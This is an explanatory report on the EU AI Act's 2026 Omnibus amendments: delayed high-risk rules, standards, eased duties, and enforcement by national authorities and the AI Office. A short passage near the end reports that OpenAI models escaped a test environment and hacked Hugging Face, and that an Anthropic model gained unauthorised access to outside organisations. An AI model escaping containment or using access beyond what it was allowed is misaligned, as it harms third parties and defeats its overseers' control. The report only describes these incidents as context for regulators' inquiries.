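BEUC's fallback demand in February 2026 was that any extension be unconditional, limited in time and non-renewable, and it got the first two. Fixed dates are better for consumers than a deadline that depends on a Commission decision, and they also let companies plan. But the EU chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready. That probably made little difference to consumers, because the standards were progressing slowly. No clause against renewal could have guaranteed that the EU wouldn't amend the dates again, and the EU has now shown that it will move them when standards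 are late.

BEUC also wanted the transparency rules to apply on time "at the very minimum". It nearly got this for labelling, where only systems already on the market got extra time, and only four months. In June, BEUC called the delay to the high-risk rules the Omnibus's "most consequential change". That is a fair judgement, because consumers will wait 16 months longer for the Annex III rules and a year longer for the rules on products. Systems that go on sale in the meantime can also stay outside the rules even after the delay ends.

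### Where the standards stand

By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the harmonised standards, EN 18286 on quality management. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers how a provider organises its work, such as its procedures for testing systems and monitoring them after sale. It does not specify how much bias in a credit score is too much.

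The other standards are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026), both went to enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is listed for publication in January 2027. The quality management standard took about a year from enquiry to publication. At that pace, the risk management standard would appear around May 2027, and the Commission would still have to review it. Providers might then have only a few months to apply it before December 2027, and industry could make the same case for another delay.

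The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It instead refers companies to the voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### Other duties the Omnibus eased

The Omnibus extends some concessions for small businesses to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees. In the Commission's proposal, these concessions included simpler technical documentation, proportionate quality management and lower maximum fines. BEUC objected that duties should depend on a system's risk, not the size of the company that provides it. For example, a company with 300 staff can supply lenders with credit-scoring software that assesses millions of people. The legislators replied that growing companies face administrative burdens similar to those of small ones, and extended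 the concessions "where appropriate". BEUC's argument is strongest on fines, because lower fines weaken the incentive to comply. Simpler paperwork matters less, since the system must still meet the high-risk requirements.

BEUC did better on AI literacy, which is staff's understanding of the AI systems they use. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on public authorities to encourage training. BEUC replied that companies were best placed to train their own staff, and that a lack of enforcement cases so early on proved nothing. The final text keeps a duty on companies, but only to take measures to "support the development" of literacy. Authorities can still act against a company that does nothing, but will find it harder to challenge one that offers poor training.

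The third change widens the permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, health or religion, to detect and correct bias in AI. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases. The Omnibus extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. BEUC had asked the legislators to reject the extension or limit it to clearly defined cases. It feared that companies would judge for themselves whether they needed the data and then reuse it for other purposes. The final text keeps the original safeguards and allows such use only where "strictly necessary", but a company still makes the first judgement about whether it is.

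BEUC's claim that other methods can find bias without sensitive data is less convincing. The research it cited is a paper on explainable AI in algorithmic trading, which is quite different from lending or recruitment. To find out whether a lender refuses one ethnic group more often, someone has to know or estimate the applicants' ethnic origin. However, the risk of reuse is real, and the timing increases it. The legislators wanted to let companies start these checks while preparing for the high-risk rules, so a credit-scoring company may process sensitive data for them now, although its duty under the Act to look for bias begins only in December 2027.

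## Who enforces the Act

Most providers of high-risk systems will check their own compliance, so consumers depend on the authorities that can step in afterwards. The AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office, and the AI Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger share.

### National authorities and the AI Office

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority to supervise AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, require the provider to correct a system, and impose penalties. A country with several authorities must name one as its single point of contact for the public and for other countries.

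Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies, have a supporting role. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* explains that they can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act and can ask a market surveillance authority to test a high-risk system. They cannot fine anyone under the AI Act, though a data protection authority can still impose fines under the GDPR.

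The AI Office is the only body that supervises general-purpose AI models. Since the Omnibus, it also has sole responsibility for two kinds of AI system:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

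The first category has exceptions, including AI in Annex I products and systems provided by banks, which stay with national supervisors.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for AI systems.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

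The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small businesses. The Omnibus extends the lower figure to small mid-caps, except for banned practices. BEUC had requested this exception in April 2026. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching most duties therefore falls from €15 million to €3 million, but remains €35 million for banned practices.

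### A complaint about a chatbot

Suppose a father in Latvia believes that a chatbot on a very large social network exploits his 13-year-old daughter's age and pushes her into dangerous dieting. Article 5 bans such exploitation if it is likely to cause significant harm. The network's owner developed the chatbot using a model licensed from another company.

Before the Omnibus, the father would have complained to the Latvian market surveillance authority, which could have investigated the platform's owner. The AI Office had powers over a chatbot only if the same company had developed both the chatbot and its underlying model, and even then its powers were not exclusive.

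The AI Office has been solely responsible for such cases since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a public complaint tool that the father can use to complain to the AI Office directly. If he goes to the Latvian authority instead, it can only ask the AI Office to act, and only if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement. Within four months, the AI Office must tell the authority that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. This deadline does not cover the investigation itself, and Article 75 does not entitle the father to a reply.

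The DSA already requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services and undergo audits, and the Omnibus treats these as the starting point for examining the chatbot. But according to a recital by the European Parliament and Council, officials may use information gathered under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The Commission's DSA team could therefore hold documents that support the father's complaint, and the AI Office might have to request them again.

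The same problem could arise with ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine. The policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald recommended that the two teams connect their risk assessments (analysis summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Must an authority be free from government instructions?

On 25 June 2024, before the Act entered into force, BEUC wrote on behalf of 34 civil society organisations to Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, about the independence of national authorities. In the letter, *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), the signatories cited Article 70(1), which requires authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". They asked the Commission to tell member states that no market surveillance authority under the Act may take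 instructions from the government.

BEUC objected to the authorities that Denmark and Italy chose. Denmark chose its Agency for Digital Government, which also carries out government policy on digital public services. Italy chose the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency, whose head had appeared in a picture of a governing-party rally.

The Danish example is stronger. An agency that promotes digital public services has a reason to be lenient with public bodies that use AI, and banning ministers from giving it instructions would not remove that conflict. The Italian picture is not evidence that the government directed the agency's decisions, though it may show the political sympathies of the agency's head. BEUC could have made a better case by pointing out that Italy's prime minister appoints the agency's director.

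Article 70(1) supports BEUC's demand only in part. A minister who told an authority to drop a case against a national AI company would clearly threaten the objectivity the article is meant to safeguard. But the article does not mention instructions or forbid a ministry from running an authority. Article 52 of the GDPR is much stricter, as it requires "complete independence" and forbids members of data protection authorities from seeking or taking instructions from anybody.

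The legislators used that stricter model elsewhere in the AI Act. Under Article 74(8), the authorities that supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration and justice must meet the independence conditions of data protection law. That rule would be largely unnecessary if Article 70(1) already imposed the same conditions on every authority. BEUC acknowledged that authorities under other product safety laws may belong to a ministry, and the AI Act relies on the same enforcement system as those laws.

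BEUC's policy argument is still sound, because governments want to attract AI companies and also use AI themselves. But a Commission statement could not have guaranteed freedom from all government instructions, which would have required an amendment to the Act.

The Commission does not appear to have issued the statement. Its public guidance says that authorities should be independent and impartial but does not mention instructions. The Commission lists a government minister as Ireland's national contact point, although BEUC had wanted contact points to be independent too. Neither country BEUC criticised changed course. Italy's 2025 AI law gave both agencies a role and made the cybersecurity agency the contact point, while Denmark's first AI law, also from 2025, kept the Agency for Digital Government as the lead authority.

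### Which countries have named an authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. A week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had not announced any, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* The study found several causes, including disputes over the division of powers in France, slow legislation in Luxembourg and early elections in Germany. That September, 31 organisations warned in EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025) that the rights in the Act could remain "hollow promises".

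By April 2026 the European Commission had listed contact points for eight countries, and three of those choices still awaited final adoption. The list slightly understated progress because it had no entry for Denmark or Finland, which both had national AI laws. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) found such laws in three of the 19 countries surveyed (Denmark, Finland and Italy) and proposals in nine others.

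Nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. EU telecoms law protects these regulators from government instructions in their telecoms work. They therefore come closer to what BEUC wanted than a ministry does, although the AI Act does not itself extend that protection to their work on AI.

Denmark has an AI law, but a further government bill on supervision lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026. As a result, Denmark had not settled who would supervise the rules on chatbots and deepfakes when they began to apply in August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The industry association Dansk Industri also objected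 that companies had to comply on time but had no authority to turn to for guidance.

The Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that miss the deadline. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, giving governments more time to prepare for them, but the Act's bans and most of its transparency duties already apply.

### What BEUC wanted from the AI Office

These gaps strengthen the case for central enforcement. A Danish consumer with a complaint about ChatGPT can go to the AI Office without waiting for her own parliament to act. The European Parliament and Council argued that central supervision would be more coherent, since the Commission already oversees general-purpose models and the largest platforms. Central supervision also means that 27 countries don't each have to hire specialists to examine the same chatbot.

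BEUC accepted much of this argument. In February 2026, it welcomed wider powers for the AI Office, provided they came with safeguards, transparency and enough resources. It warned that "one bottleneck should not replace another", noting that the office was already struggling with its tasks and that consumers often turn to national authorities first.

**Powers.** The Commission had proposed to define the AI Office's enforcement powers later, in implementing acts. BEUC wanted them in the AI Act itself, and the final law includes them. Under Articles 75a to 75d, officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and require explanations of its AI systems. The AI Office can also make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day. The Commission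 still has to settle some procedural details. It was consulting on a draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

The Omnibus adds that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but it gives no figure and leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process. The office can recover the cost of its investigations from companies that break the rules, but the fines go to the EU's general budget. BEUC therefore got a commitment in principle that it will have to defend in each budget negotiation.

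BEUC's most serious defeat was over whether national authorities could act when the Commission does not. It wanted them to be able to open their own cases against very large platforms and other systems under the AI Office's supervision. According to BEUC, the negotiating positions of Parliament and the Council supported this for platforms. The final law only lets national authorities ask the Commission to act.

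A fallback like this would not necessarily have undermined central enforcement. The DSA already has one for many of a platform's duties, which the authority in the country where the platform is based can enforce if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. Under the AI Act, if the AI Office declines to pursue the Latvian father's complaint, no other public authority can enforce the Act against the platform's owner.

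**Access to documents.** The original Article 77 let fundamental rights bodies request documents directly. The Commission wanted them to send a "reasoned request" to the market surveillance authority instead, which BEUC feared would turn those authorities into "gatekeepers". Under the final law, requests still go through the authority but need not be reasoned. The authority must provide access without undue delay, and must obtain the documents from the company if necessary.

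By April, BEUC was mainly asking for prompt access and a clause preserving the bodies' powers under other laws, and it got both. So a data protection authority can still demand documents directly under the GDPR. An equality body with weak powers will depend more on the market surveillance authority, which is a particular problem in countries that have not appointed one.

BEUC wanted all rules on penalties to require that they be "dissuasive". Article 99 still requires this of national penalties, but the new provisions on the AI Office omit the word and describe its daily penalties only as "effective and proportionate". The omission probably matters little, because the AI Office can impose daily penalties in addition to the same maximum fines as national authorities.

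BEUC applied a different standard to the AI Office than to national authorities, although its objection to the Danish agency also applies to the Office. The AI Office belongs to the Commission department that Viola headed when BEUC wrote to him, and that department also promotes the use of AI. The EU treaties protect the Commission from instructions by national governments, but not from its own political priorities. In 2026 BEUC asked for safeguards and accountability at the AI Office, but not for its separation from the Commission's political leadership.

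### The first four months

The AI Office gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. The *New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk, put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September.

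The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed this first use of the new powers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), but the Commission did not name the providers.

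The requests followed several security incidents. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office demanded information after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Office had asked both companies for more, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices.

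Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. That exemption would be a weaker defence for a company retesting a model already on the market.

The Commission has threatened stronger action than it has taken. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies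 report about their own models.

The AI Office started promptly, sending its first requests three weeks after gaining its powers. The demand for verification is harder to meet, because a team of about 40 can send questions to dozens of companies much more easily than it can test their answers. BEUC's warning about staffing therefore looks justified. The reported requests also concern security and copyright more than how chatbots treat their users, although the AI Office is now solely responsible for enforcing the Act against the providers of many of the most widely used chatbots.
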